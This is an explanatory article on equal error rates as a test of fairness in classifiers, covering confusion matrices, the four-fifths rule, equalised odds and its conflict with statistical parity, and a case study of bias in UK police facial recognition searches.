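# Equal Error Rates Across Protected Groups as a Test of Fair Classification, and Its Limits

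## How a classifier can be unfair to a group

Equality of error rates is one of several tests for whether an automated decision rule is fair to people of different races, sexes or other legally protected groups. A rule passes when it makes mistakes about each group equally often. The test matters most for decisions such as granting bail, approving loans or stopping pedestrians, where a mistake can deprive a person of money or liberty, and a rule that looks accurate overall may still make most of its mistakes about one group.

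A classifier is a rule that takes information about a person, such as income and credit history, and returns a guess about something its user cannot yet observe, such as whether that person will repay a loan. A binary classifier returns either "positive" or "negative". Whether a positive is good for the person depends on the use. A lender may use it to mean "will repay", which gets the applicant the loan, while a police force may use it to mean "search this person".

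Programmers rarely write such rules by hand. They collect training examples, each of which pairs facts about one person (the features) with a label, positive or negative, and run a learning algorithm to find a rule whose predictions match the labels as closely as possible. In the usual design, which the textbook chapter *Classification* describes, the algorithm produces a risk score, an estimate of how likely a positive label is for someone with those features. The classifier then predicts "positive" for everyone whose score is above a threshold. A threshold of one half gives the fewest errors, which is the right goal when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, but the threshold should be higher when wrongly calling someone positive is worse.

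### Counting the mistakes

Accuracy, the share of a classifier's guesses that are right, can be a misleading measure of its quality. *Classification* describes a classifier that predicts, for every individual, no traffic fatality in the coming year. It would nearly always be right but would be useless for assessing risk. Statisticians therefore sort the guesses by prediction and label into a table of four cells, called the confusion matrix.

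The table below shows a confusion matrix for each gender in a hiring example from the online chapter *Group Fairness Metrics*, which trains a simple model on invented applicants. The features include years of experience, a test score and an interview score, and the label is whether the employer hired the applicant. The counts are calculated from the rates and group sizes in the chapter.

| | Women | Men | Non-binary |
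|---|---|---|---|
| Hired, and the classifier says hire (true positive) | 51 | 120 | 9 |
| Hired, but the classifier says reject (false negative) | 18 | 28 | 5 |
| Not hired, but the classifier says hire (false positive) | 15 | 28 | 2 |
| Not hired, and the classifier says reject (true negative) | 360 | 478 | 86 |
| Total | 444 | 654 | 102 |

The base rate is the share of a group whose label is positive. It is 15.5% for women (69 of 444) and 22.6% for men (148 of 654). The selection rate is the share that the classifier classifies as positive, correctly or not. It is 14.9% for women (66 of 444) and, by coincidence, the same as the base rate for men (148 of 654, or 22.6%).

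Each of the two error rates is calculated over only part of a group. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the classifier classifies as positive, which is 15 of 375 women (4.0%) and 28 of 506 men (5.5%). The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom it classifies as negative, which is 18 of 69 women (26%) and 28 of 148 men (19%). The literature often uses the true positive rate, which is one minus the false negative rate.

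How a classifier's errors compare across groups depends a good deal on the denominator. Counting both kinds of mistake, the classifier is wrong about 7.4% of the women and 8.6% of the men, so it seems to serve women slightly better. Among applicants whom the employer hired, however, it rejects 26% of the women and 19% of the men. Non-binary applicants have the lowest overall error rate of the three groups (6.9%) but the highest false negative rate (36%), although the latter is based on only 14 people. Most applicants in every group have a negative label, and the classifier correctly rejects nearly all of them, so the overall error rate obscures how often it wrongly rejects the few whom the employer hired.

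All these figures compare the classifier's decisions with a recorded label, the outcome written in the data. That label stands in for the true outcome and may differ from it. Here the recorded label is whether the employer hired someone, and the true outcome is whether that person could do the job. If the employer used to turn away capable women, each of them the classifier also rejects counts as a true negative.

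### Treatment and impact

Discrimination laws in many countries distinguish two ways of being unfair to a group. Disparate treatment means treating otherwise similar people differently because of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. Disparate impact means that a rule disproportionately harms one group even though it does not mention the protected attribute. For example, a police force that sets the same minimum height for all recruits will turn away far more women than men.

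A programmer can rule out disparate treatment, at least in this narrow sense, by withholding the protected attribute from the classifier. That may do very little about disparate impact, because other features can carry the same information. *Classification* gives the example of visits to pinterest.com, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States. A browsing history contains many such features, and together they predict gender well enough for a learning algorithm to use them in place of the missing attribute.

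The best-known test for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, which has been in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employee selection since 1978. Under this rule, federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the rate for the most favoured group as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). In the hiring example, the women's selection rate is 66% of the men's. If the men's figures stayed the same, the classifier would have to pick 81 women instead of 66 to reach 80%.

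For non-binary applicants the ratio is even lower, at 48%, but it rests on only 11 selected people. Under the guidelines, a large gap may not count if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant, while a gap of less than a fifth can count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The rule therefore works as a warning sign, and an employer may still be able to justify the practice as necessary for the job. *Group Fairness Metrics* also cautions that equal selection rates do not by themselves make a classifier comply with the law.

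The rule may soon be rescinded. According to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned in July 2026 to rescind the interpretive guidelines that contain it, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposed rescission has gone to the White House for review. Employers would still be liable for disparate impact, since that liability is in the statute, and researchers will probably keep using the 80% figure as a convenient benchmark whatever the agency does.

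### Mistreatment, and six pedestrians

Neither of these notions depends on whether the decisions are correct. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) proposed a third that does, which they call disparate mistreatment. A classifier shows disparate mistreatment if its misclassification rates differ between protected groups. They illustrate it with a fictitious version of stop-and-frisk, the New York police programme of stopping pedestrians on suspicion of carrying an illegal weapon. Three classifiers, C1, C2 and C3, decide whether to stop each of six people. Officers can see two signs, a suspicious bulge in the clothing and closeness to a crime scene. The example also specifies who is actually armed.

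| Pedestrian | Bulge | Near crime scene | Armed | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | stop | stop |
| Man 2 | yes | no | yes | stop | stop | let pass |
| Man 3 | no | yes | no | stop | let pass | stop |
| Woman 1 | yes | yes | yes | stop | let pass | stop |
| Woman 2 | yes | no | no | stop | stop | stop |
| Woman 3 | no | no | yes | let pass | stop | let pass |

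C1 stops anyone who shows at least one of the two signs. The rule does not use gender, so there is no disparate treatment. Man 1 and Woman 1 show the same signs and get the same decision, as do Man 2 and Woman 2. But C1 stops all three men and only two of the three women. This is disparate impact, and it disadvantages men if we assume that people prefer not to be stopped. C1 stops both armed men, Man 1 and Man 2. Of the two armed women, it stops Woman 1 but misses Woman 3, who shows neither sign. The false negative rate is therefore zero for men and one half for women. The false positive rates are equal, since C1 stops the one unarmed man and the one unarmed woman.

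C2 stops two of the three people in each group, so an auditor who looked only at selection rates would find no unfairness. C2 is right about every man: it stops Man 1 and Man 2, who are armed, and lets Man 3 go, who is not. Among the women, it lets Woman 1 go although she is armed, stops Woman 2 although she is unarmed, and correctly stops Woman 3, who is armed. The false negative rate is therefore zero for men and one half for women, and the false positive rate is zero for men and one for women. Both differences are disparate mistreatment. C2 also commits disparate treatment, because Man 1 and Woman 1 show identical signs and it stops only Man 1.

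C3 also stops two people in each group (Man 1 and Man 3, Woman 1 and Woman 2). It misses one armed man (Man 2) and one armed woman (Woman 3), and it stops the only unarmed man and the only unarmed woman. Both groups have a false negative rate of one half and a false positive rate of one, so C3 has neither disparate mistreatment nor disparate impact. It still has disparate treatment. Man 2, who is armed, and Woman 2, who is not, both have a bulge in their clothing and are both away from the crime scene, yet C3 stops only Woman 2.

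C3 is wrong about four of the six pedestrians, whereas C1 is wrong about three and C2 about two. The only classifier of the three with equal error rates is therefore also the least accurate. This is possible because the requirement compares error rates between groups but does not limit how high they can be.

The example does not force a choice between the three kinds of unfairness, because a fourth rule, which Zafar and colleagues do not list, avoids them all. Under this rule, police stop only people who show both signs, which means only Man 1 and Woman 1. The rule ignores gender, selects one person in three from each group, misses one armed person in each, and never selects anyone unarmed. It makes only two mistakes, as few as C2. But the example is unusually favourable because the same share of men and women, two in three, carry weapons. Real groups often have different base rates, which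 makes such a rule much harder to find.

### Which mistakes, and who checked them

"Misclassification rate" can mean several things, and Zafar and colleagues let the choice depend on the application. A court deciding whether to jail defendants before trial might insist only on equal false positive rates, on the view that jailing an innocent person is worse than releasing a guilty one. In lending, where a positive answer means granting the loan, one might care more about false negatives, which are creditworthy applicants the bank refuses. Two other measures use the classifier's answers as the denominator. The false discovery rate is the share of positive answers that are wrong, and the false omission rate is the share of negative answers that are wrong. The false discovery rate may be the better measure when acting on a positive answer is expensive, as treating a disease can be.

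The distinction matters for the actual New York programme. Zafar and colleagues count unequal rates of weapon discovery across races as disparate mistreatment, and they cite Goel, Rao and Shroff as finding higher false positive rates in stops of black pedestrians than of white ones. But a discovery rate is the fraction of stopped people found with weapons, so its complement is a false discovery rate. Computing a false positive rate as defined above would also require the number of unarmed people whom officers let pass, which is unknown because nobody searched the people who were let pass.

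Because disparate mistreatment depends on checked outcomes, Zafar and colleagues recommend it for settings where someone can establish whether a past decision was right, such as when a search shows whether a person was carrying a weapon. Where the labels may only repeat the biased judgements of earlier decision-makers, they consider disparate mistreatment hard to assess and find disparate impact more appealing, because one can measure it without labels. Their paper uses lending as an example of both kinds of setting, which can be consistent because lending data can have different labels. A bank can check whether a borrower repaid, but a label that records whether a loan officer approved the application may repeat a bad decision.

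## What it means for errors to be independent of group membership

Two teams proposed equal error rates as a fairness criterion at about the same time. Zafar and colleagues used the term disparate mistreatment for error rates that differ between groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, called equality of these rates equalised odds. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge the other paper as concurrent work and regard the two notions as equivalent.

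The formal definition needs three symbols. Let A be the protected attribute, Y the label, and Ŷ ("Y hat") the classifier's prediction. A classifier satisfies equalised odds if Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y. In other words, once we know someone's label, learning their group tells us nothing more about how the classifier will classify them. When each of the three can only be 0 or 1, the definition comes down to two equations, in which the vertical bar means "given that":

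P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 0)

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The first equation equalizes the false positive rates, and the second equalizes the true positive rates and therefore the false negative rates. Predictions can still be correlated with group membership, but only to the extent that the labels are. In practice, Y is the recorded label, though Hardt and colleagues describe it as the true outcome.

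### Which errors to equalise

Equalised odds requires two error rates to be equal across groups. A test can instead require only one of the five rates introduced earlier to be equal, and the choice of rate matters a great deal. Suppose a bank assesses 200 applicants from each of two groups, and in each group 100 would repay a loan and 100 would not. A positive prediction means "will repay", and the bank lends to everyone who gets one.

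| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, gets the loan | 80 | 100 |
| Would repay, refused | 20 | 0 |
| Would default, gets the loan | 0 | 20 |
| Would default, refused | 100 | 80 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 0% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 0% | 17% |
| False omission rate | 17% | 0% |

The bank makes 20 mistakes about each group, so the overall error rates are equal. But all its mistakes about Group 1 are refusals of people who would have repaid, and all its mistakes about Group 2 are loans to people who will default. It refuses one in five reliable borrowers in Group 1 and none in Group 2.

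The overall rate can mislead in the other direction as well, because it is a weighted average of the other two rates. If b is the base rate, then

overall error rate = b × (false negative rate) + (1 − b) × (false positive rate).

A classifier with a false negative rate of 25% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups satisfies equalised odds exactly. Yet it is wrong about 7% of people in a group with a base rate of 10%, and about 15% in a group with a base rate of 50%. A difference in overall error between groups, or the lack of one, is therefore poor evidence of whether a classifier satisfies equalised odds.

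Zafar and colleagues suggest equalising false positive rates for bail and false negative rates for lending. The choices differ because a positive prediction in bail means that the defendant is likely to offend and leads to jail, while in lending it leads to a loan. Both choices protect people who merit the good outcome, namely defendants who would not have offended and borrowers who would have repaid. Hardt and colleagues generalise this by letting Y = 1 stand for the favourable outcome and requiring only the second equation, equal true positive rates. They call this weaker criterion equal opportunity. It typically reduces accuracy less than equalised odds does, because the classifier has to satisfy only one equation.

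Equal opportunity does not constrain how a classifier treats people with the unfavourable label. This seems a real omission in lending, since a default can damage the borrower as well as the bank, and a lender that makes most of its bad loans to one group may be harming that group. In bail, the error left unconstrained is releasing someone who goes on to offend, which mainly harms victims. If victims tend to come from the same group as the offender, equal false positive rates could still leave one group less protected than another.

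Medical treatment is different because the burden of treatment falls on everyone with a positive prediction. A patient considering surgery knows her test result but not whether she has the disease, so she would like to know how often a positive result is wrong. That is the false discovery rate, which makes it a suitable measure for expensive or risky treatments. (Predictive parity means equal false discovery rates across groups.) The false omission rate is how often a negative result is wrong, which matters to a patient whom the doctor sends home. For a cheap and harmless treatment, the main worry is the sick people who never get it, so the false negative rate is probably the better choice.

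A perfect predictor satisfies equalised odds, since its false positive rate is zero and its true positive rate is one in every group. A coin flip also satisfies it, since both rates are one half in every group, as does a bank that refuses every applicant. Hardt and colleagues point out that such trivial solutions always exist, so they look for the classifier that meets the condition with the smallest expected loss.

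They also argue that the criterion is easier to meet when the classifier is more accurate. Two error rates cannot differ by more than the larger one, so if both are below 2%, the gap is below two percentage points. But the ratio between the rates has no such limit, so one group can still suffer a rare mistake a hundred times as often as another.

### Scores and thresholds

Many systems produce a risk score and leave the choice of threshold to the user. Each threshold gives a different classifier with its own pair of error rates. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows all of these pairs by plotting the true positive rate (vertical axis) against the false positive rate (horizontal axis) for every possible threshold. The curve starts at the bottom left corner, where the threshold is so high that nobody is classified as positive and both rates are zero. Both rates rise as the threshold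 falls, and the curve ends at the top right corner, where everybody is classified as positive. The curve for a useless score is the diagonal between these corners, and the curve for a perfect score passes through the top left corner.

Hardt and colleagues extend equalised odds to scores by requiring the score to be independent of the protected attribute given the label. Every threshold on such a score gives a classifier with equal error rates across groups. The groups' ROC curves must therefore coincide, and each threshold must mark the same point on every curve.

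Two groups can have identical ROC curves and still have different error rates under a single threshold. Suppose a credit score runs ten points too low for everyone in Group 2 but is otherwise as informative as it is for Group 1. The ROC curves are identical because a threshold of 50 for Group 2 gives the same error rates as a threshold of 60 for Group 1. But a bank that applies a threshold of 60 to everyone will refuse a larger share of reliable borrowers in Group 2. One way to equalize the error rates is to set a separate threshold for each group. If one group's curve lies below the other's, the score is less informative about that group, and changing the threshold cannot fix that.

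A lender with one fixed threshold needs equal error rates only at that threshold. Equality at every threshold is a more demanding condition, and it matters when different users set different thresholds or when somebody may change the threshold after the audit.

### Measuring the rates

An auditor needs only each person's group, prediction and label, not the features or the inner workings of the classifier. Hardt and colleagues call criteria of this kind "oblivious". With two groups, the data reduce to eight counts, one confusion matrix per group, so an outsider can audit a scoring formula that is kept secret. However, the counts do not show why the errors differ. Hardt and colleagues show that different causal structures, which people might judge quite differently, can produce identical statistics.

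Even the three facts can be hard to obtain. Many organisations do not record race, and a bank never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Since no real classifier has exactly equal rates, someone must decide how large a gap to tolerate. Zafar and colleagues let the rates differ by up to a small number ε (epsilon), which the designer chooses. With ε at five percentage points, false negative rates of 20% and 24% pass, but 20% and 26% fail. The definition does not determine the right value. A tolerance in percentage points also treats rates of 1% and 5% like rates of 41% and 45%, although in the first pair one group suffers the mistake five times as often.

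Chance also affects measured error rates. A group may have thousands of members but only a few with positive labels, and the false negative rate is calculated from those few. With 10 positive labels, a single mistake changes the rate by 10 percentage points. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for an error rate p among n independent people is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. If the rate is 20%, the standard error is about 13 points with 10 people and 1.3 points with 1,000.

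In the invented hiring data, the false negative rate of 36% for non-binary applicants comes from 5 mistakes among 14 people. One more mistake would have made it 43%, and one fewer would have made it 29%. The gap between women (26%) and men (19%) is 7 points with a standard error of about 6, so chance could easily explain it too. An auditor needs about 1,100 people with positive labels in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between rates of 20% and 25% at the conventional 5% significance level. At a base rate of 10%, that means about 11,000 people per group. A small audit that finds no significant gap is therefore weak evidence of equal error rates.

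### Face searches on the Police National Database

Face recognition is one of the few applications in which a tester can be nearly certain of the labels, because the tester chooses whose photographs go into the database. It also shows how much the threshold can affect whether error rates are equal across groups.

UK police can compare a photograph of an unknown suspect, for example from CCTV, with the custody photographs on the Police National Database. The database holds over 16.5 million facial records, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. The software gives each stored photograph a similarity score and lists the most similar ones. If the user sets a face-match threshold, the list leaves out photographs that score below it.

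The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which the Home Office commissioned and released that December, tests the software behind these searches, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID version 5.5. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that this version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since.

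The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, who came from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. It built a database of about 180,000 real custody photographs, roughly 30,000 for each combination of three ethnic groups and two genders, and added reference photographs of the volunteers. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people whose own reference photograph it had left out. The first set of searches has positive labels, and the true positive identification rate is the share of them that return the right person. Any match in the second set is wrong, and the false positive identification rate is the share of those searches that return a match above the threshold.

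| Person searched for | Right person found, threshold 0.9 | Wrong match, threshold 0.9 | Right person found, threshold 0.8 | Wrong match, threshold 0.8 | Wrong match, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 91.3% | 0% | 98.7% | 0.04% | 11.6% |
| Asian | 97.9% | 0% | 99.4% | 4.0% | 43.7% |
| Black | 86.9% | 0% | 99.2% | 5.5% | 51.0% |
| Black men | 83.0% | 0% | 98.9% | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 90.1% | 0% | 99.4% | 9.9% | 71.6% |

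At a threshold of 0.9 the software returned no wrong matches, so the false positive rates were equal across groups. But it missed 13% of the Black volunteers, 9% of the white volunteers and 2% of the Asian volunteers. At 0.8 it found nearly everybody, but the false positive rates became unequal. The software therefore fails equalised odds at both settings, though it could be called fair at 0.9 on false positives alone and nearly fair at 0.8 on true positives alone. For people whose photographs are in the database, false positives matter more, because a wrong match can make an innocent person a suspect.

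The figures for Black men and Black women show why an audit should also look at combinations of attributes. At 0.8, the average of 5.5% describes neither group well. An audit by gender alone would have found 3.8% for women and 1.5% for men, and would have missed the 9.9% rate for Black women.

The sample included 60 Black women, and the laboratory gives a standard error of 2.6 percentage points for their false positive rate, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 15%. That standard error is about twice what the number of searches would suggest, probably because several photographs of the same woman tend to succeed or fail together. Precision therefore depends more on the number of people than on the number of photographs. Still, the difference between Black women and Black men is much too large to be due to chance (p < 0.001), as is the difference between white volunteers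 and the other two ethnic groups.

The ratio between the rates is far less certain. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a letter to the Home Secretary from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, repeats a campaign group's point that at certain settings a false positive is 100 times more likely for Asian faces than for white ones. That matches the laboratory's rates of 4.0% and 0.04%. But the standard error of the white rate is also 0.04 points, as it would be if a single white volunteer had produced all the wrong matches. If so, the ratio would have roughly halved with one more such volunteer and been infinite with none. It is safer to say that wrong matches were very rare for white faces and occurred in about one search in 20 for Asian and Black faces.

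A false positive rate by group also does not directly show who comes under suspicion. A wrong match harms the stranger in the database, who usually, but not always, belongs to the same demographic group as the person in the search photograph. The laboratory therefore estimated who would appear as the top wrong match at a threshold of 0.7 if searches followed the pattern of arrests. White men account for 69% of those arrests but would be 29% of the wrong matches. Asian men account for 7% of arrests and would be 27% of the wrong matches, while Black women account for 1% and would be 9%. These estimates assume a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have. The laboratory also stresses that the mix of people the police search for can affect the result more than the algorithm's bias.

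The test photographs were generally of good quality, and blurred CCTV images could shift the scores and require a different threshold. The test also did not cover what officers do with the results. According to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of government answers in Parliament, a trained user and an investigating officer must visually assess every potential match and treat it as intelligence, not evidence. That check could leave fewer innocent people under suspicion, but we cannot tell from the laboratory's figures whether it reduces the gap between groups.

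The choice of threshold has been contentious. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use the system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024, according to another answer on Parallel Parliament. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, heard about it over a year later. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called the delay disappointing.

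### The replacement

The Home Office has bought a new algorithm from another company, Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a test on the same volunteers and photographs. Idemia's scores use a different scale. The highest score for a wrong person was 3,051 and the lowest for a right person was 3,981, so any threshold between them gave no errors of either kind for any group. The new algorithm satisfied equalised odds on this test because it was a perfect predictor.

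Outside that range, differences between groups reappeared. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 3.5% for white volunteers, 6.3% for Asian volunteers and 6.6% for Black volunteers, but these differences were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4% of Asian, 95.2% of white and 92.5% of Black volunteers, and the Asian rate was significantly higher than the others.

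Even with no mistakes among n independent people, the true error rate could be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level, which is 5% for the 60 Black women. The laboratory also identified the error-free range after seeing the scores. The wide gap between the scores of right and wrong matches is reassuring, but harder photographs might narrow or close it.

The laboratory counts a system as equitable if the groups' results do not differ, if they differ by no more than chance would explain, or if the difference does not affect people in actual use. The new algorithm meets this standard in the error-free range, so it matters whether police stay within that range. After the policing minister wrote that the algorithm "can be used" at settings without statistically significant bias, the Joint Committee on Human Rights asked in March 2026 whether police would have to use those settings.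 According to Parallel Parliament, the Home Office does not issue guidance on thresholds and leaves it to police chiefs and individual forces to consider how equitable the technology is.

The minister had also told the committee that forces would pilot the new algorithm, and the committee inferred that police elsewhere were still using the old one. That may have remained true for much of 2026. In November the police inspectorate reported that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's coverage, *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published the same month, promised legislation and an independent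 oversight body with powers to enforce standards.

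## Why equal error rates are not equal selection rates

A classifier can have the same error rates for two groups and still select a much larger share of one of them. Output parity, also called demographic or statistical parity, rules this out by requiring the same selection rate in every group. Simple arithmetic connects the two requirements.

Let b be a group's base rate, TPR its true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate. The people whom the classifier selects correctly make up b × TPR of the group, and those whom it selects by mistake make up (1 − b) × FPR. Adding these and rearranging gives

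selection rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × b.

Under equalised odds both groups have the same TPR and FPR, so only b can differ between them. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in selection rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates.

Suppose a lender assesses 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both. In Group 1, 60% of applicants would repay, compared with 30% in Group 2.

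| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Would repay, gets the loan | 480 | 240 |
| Would default | 400 | 700 |
| Would default, gets the loan | 80 | 140 |
| Selection rate | 56% | 38% |

The lender satisfies equalised odds exactly, since a reliable borrower has an 80% chance of a loan in either group. But Group 2's selection rate is only 68% of Group 1's, so the lender would fail the four-fifths rule. To pass, it would have to lend to 448 people in Group 2 instead of 380. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2020) cites a finding by Raghavan and colleagues that hiring software vendors treat the rule as a hard constraint rather than a warning sign.

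A more accurate classifier would do worse on this rule. With perfect predictions, the selection rates would equal the base rates, and the ratio would fall to 50%. With a true positive rate of 65% and a false positive rate of 35%, the selection rates would be 53% and 44%, and the ratio of 83% would pass. The lender could therefore comply by switching to a less accurate one, but reliable borrowers in Group 2 would then get loans 65% of the time instead of 80%.

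### Partly equalised outcomes

In the lending example, the base rates differ by 30 percentage points but the selection rates by only 18. McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, proved that equalised odds nearly always makes the gap in selection rates smaller than the gap in base rates. He calls the multiplier TPR − FPR the equalised outcomes coefficient, α. The selection rates are equal when α is 0 and differ by as much as the base rates when α is 1.

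Under equalised odds, α must lie strictly between 0 and 1 if the base rates differ, the classifier makes some mistakes, and it selects people with positive labels more often than people with negative ones. Most classifiers that predict what people will do probably meet these mild conditions.

McNamara also covers the more realistic case in which error rates are only roughly equal. Suppose that each group's true and false positive rates are within a fraction δ (delta) of the rates for everybody. The gap in selection rates can then differ from its exact value by at most δ × β, where

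β = s × TPR + (2 − s) × FPR

and s is the sum of the two base rates. In the lending example s is 0.9 and β is 0.94. If δ is 10%, so that the true positive rates may be anywhere from 72% to 88%, the gap must be between about 9 and 27 points. The bound does not allow equal selection rates until δ reaches about 19%.

An experiment in the same paper shows how far an ordinary model can be from equalised odds. McNamara trained a logistic regression, a statistical model that outputs probabilities, to predict reoffending within two years, using 7,214 records from Broward County, Florida, published by the news organisation ProPublica.

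| | African-American | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reoffence rate | 54.1% | 39.9% |
| Average prediction | 55.2% | 40.7% |
| Average prediction for non-reoffenders | 47.8% | 36.2% |
| Average prediction for reoffenders | 61.5% | 47.4% |

The gap in the model's predictions almost exactly matched the observed gap (14.5 points against 14.2). An imperfect model cannot match the observed gap under equalised odds, and this one violated them by giving African-Americans higher predicted risks both among people who reoffended and among those who did not.

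Across both groups, the average prediction was 55.7% for reoffenders and 41.4% for non-reoffenders, so α was about 0.14. If those averages had applied within each group, the groups' average predictions would have differed by only about 2 points. This calculation treats each predicted probability as the chance of a positive decision. Applying a threshold to the predictions would probably separate reoffenders from non-reoffenders more sharply, and the gap between the groups would then be larger.

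McNamara interprets the theorem as a warning about stereotyping. An imperfect model that reproduces the whole difference between groups will tend to be unfair to atypical individuals, such as non-reoffenders from a group with a high reoffence rate. Avoiding this unfairness means partly equalising outcomes, so requiring equal error rates already means accepting some movement towards output parity. But this movement comes from the classifier's mistakes. A coin flip has an α of zero and equalises selection rates, so a small selection gap under equalised odds may only mean that the classifier is weak.

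### When both parities can hold

Both requirements hold together only if the gap in selection rates is zero, that is, if

(TPR − FPR) × (gap in base rates) = 0.

If a classifier has both equal error rates and equal selection rates across groups, then either the groups' base rates are equal or the true positive rate equals the false positive rate. In the second case, the classifier selects people with positive and negative labels at the same rate, so its predictions carry no information about the label. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) includes this result among three impossibility theorems about fairness criteria, and *Classification* proves a version for risk scores.

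*Classification* points out that the result depends on the label having only two values. Suppose a college grades applicants as weak, middling or strong, and admits none of the weak, half of the middling and all of the strong. One group is 20% weak, 60% middling and 20% strong, while the other is 40% weak, 20% middling and 40% strong. The college admits half of each group and treats applicants with the same grade alike, even though the groups have different distributions of grades and its decisions depend on the grades.

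According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), the conflict can also disappear if only one error rate has to be equal. The lender could meet output parity by selecting 56% of each group and keeping the true positive rate at 80% in both, but the false positive rate would rise from 20% to 46% in Group 2 and stay at 20% in Group 1. It could also select 38% of each group and keep the false positive rate at 20% in both, but the true positive rate would fall from 80% to 50% in Group 1 and stay at 80% in Group 2.

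*Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak, 2026) illustrates these options with an invented mortgage lender. The bank has too many applications to investigate them all, so a classifier preselects applicants likely to repay on time. The test data contain 6,000 applicants from the "experienced workforce", of whom 2,000 repaid on time, and 2,000 from the "young workforce", of whom 200 did. The base rates are 33% and 10%. The table shows four possible classifiers, with the figure for experienced applicants first in each cell.

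| | False positive rate | True positive rate | Selection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% | 30%, 30% |
| B | 30%, 30% | 70%, 70% | 43%, 34% |
| C | 10%, 26% | 70%, 70% | 30%, 30% |
| D | 30%, 30% | 45%, 80% | 35%, 35% |

Classifier A satisfies both requirements, but it does no better than a lottery that gives everyone a 30% chance. B satisfies equalised odds but has unequal selection rates. C and D have equal selection rates, but each equalises only one of the two error rates. C passes 26% of the young applicants who would not repay on time but only 10% of the experienced ones. D misses 55% of the reliable experienced applicants and 20% of the reliable young ones.

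The table compares four different invented classifiers, so it does not show what a bank would lose by switching from one to another. C is better than B for both groups because it finds just as many reliable applicants and passes fewer unreliable ones, making 1,520 mistakes to B's 2,400. The example shows which combinations of rates are possible, but a bank would need its own data to find out what it would lose under each.

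Bargh and colleagues explain the conflict with a graph. Rearranging the selection-rate identity for a group with selection rate q gives

TPR = q/b − FPR × (1 − b)/b.

On ROC axes, this is a straight line containing every classifier that selects a share q of the group. Its slope is −2 for experienced applicants and −9 for young ones. If q is the same for both groups, the two lines cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q, which is on the diagonal, where a classifier does no better than chance.

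At any other false positive rate f, the true positive rates on the two lines differ by

(q − f) × (1/b₁ − 1/b₀),

where b₁ and b₀ are the base rates of the young and experienced applicants. For classifier D this is (0.35 − 0.30) × (10 − 3) = 0.35, which is the difference between 80% and 45%. The lines spread apart above the diagonal, where the useful classifiers are, and they spread faster when the base rates are further apart.

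This can happen even if the classifier does not use age or treat the two groups differently in any way, as long as the groups have different base rates among the people to whom the bank applies it. A classifier that passes both tests on balanced data may therefore fail one of them in use, so Bargh and colleagues recommend checking base rates in the population where an organisation uses a classifier as well as in the data used to train and test it.

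### Equal selection with unequal errors

Output parity does not guarantee equal error rates either, even when base rates are equal, as with classifier C2 in the stop-and-frisk example. The same can happen in hiring. Suppose a company has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and half of each group is qualified. It interviews everyone in Group 1 carefully and hires 300 people, all qualified. In Group 2 it hires 300 people at random, about 150 of whom are qualified.

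The selection rate is 30% in both groups, so the company satisfies output parity and the four-fifths rule. But it rejects 40% of the qualified people in Group 1 and 70% of those in Group 2, and it hires none of the unqualified people in Group 1 and 30% of those in Group 2. *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory* (Yeom and Tschantz, 2018) gives an extreme version in which a model selects half of each group but is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other.

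The careless hiring could also harm Group 2 later because, as *Classification* points out, the people hired from it will on average perform worse, which gives the group a bad record. The chapter compares this to the "glass cliff", the finding that struggling firms are more likely than others to appoint women and people of colour as chief executives. If the firm then does badly, a white man is likely to replace the chief executive.

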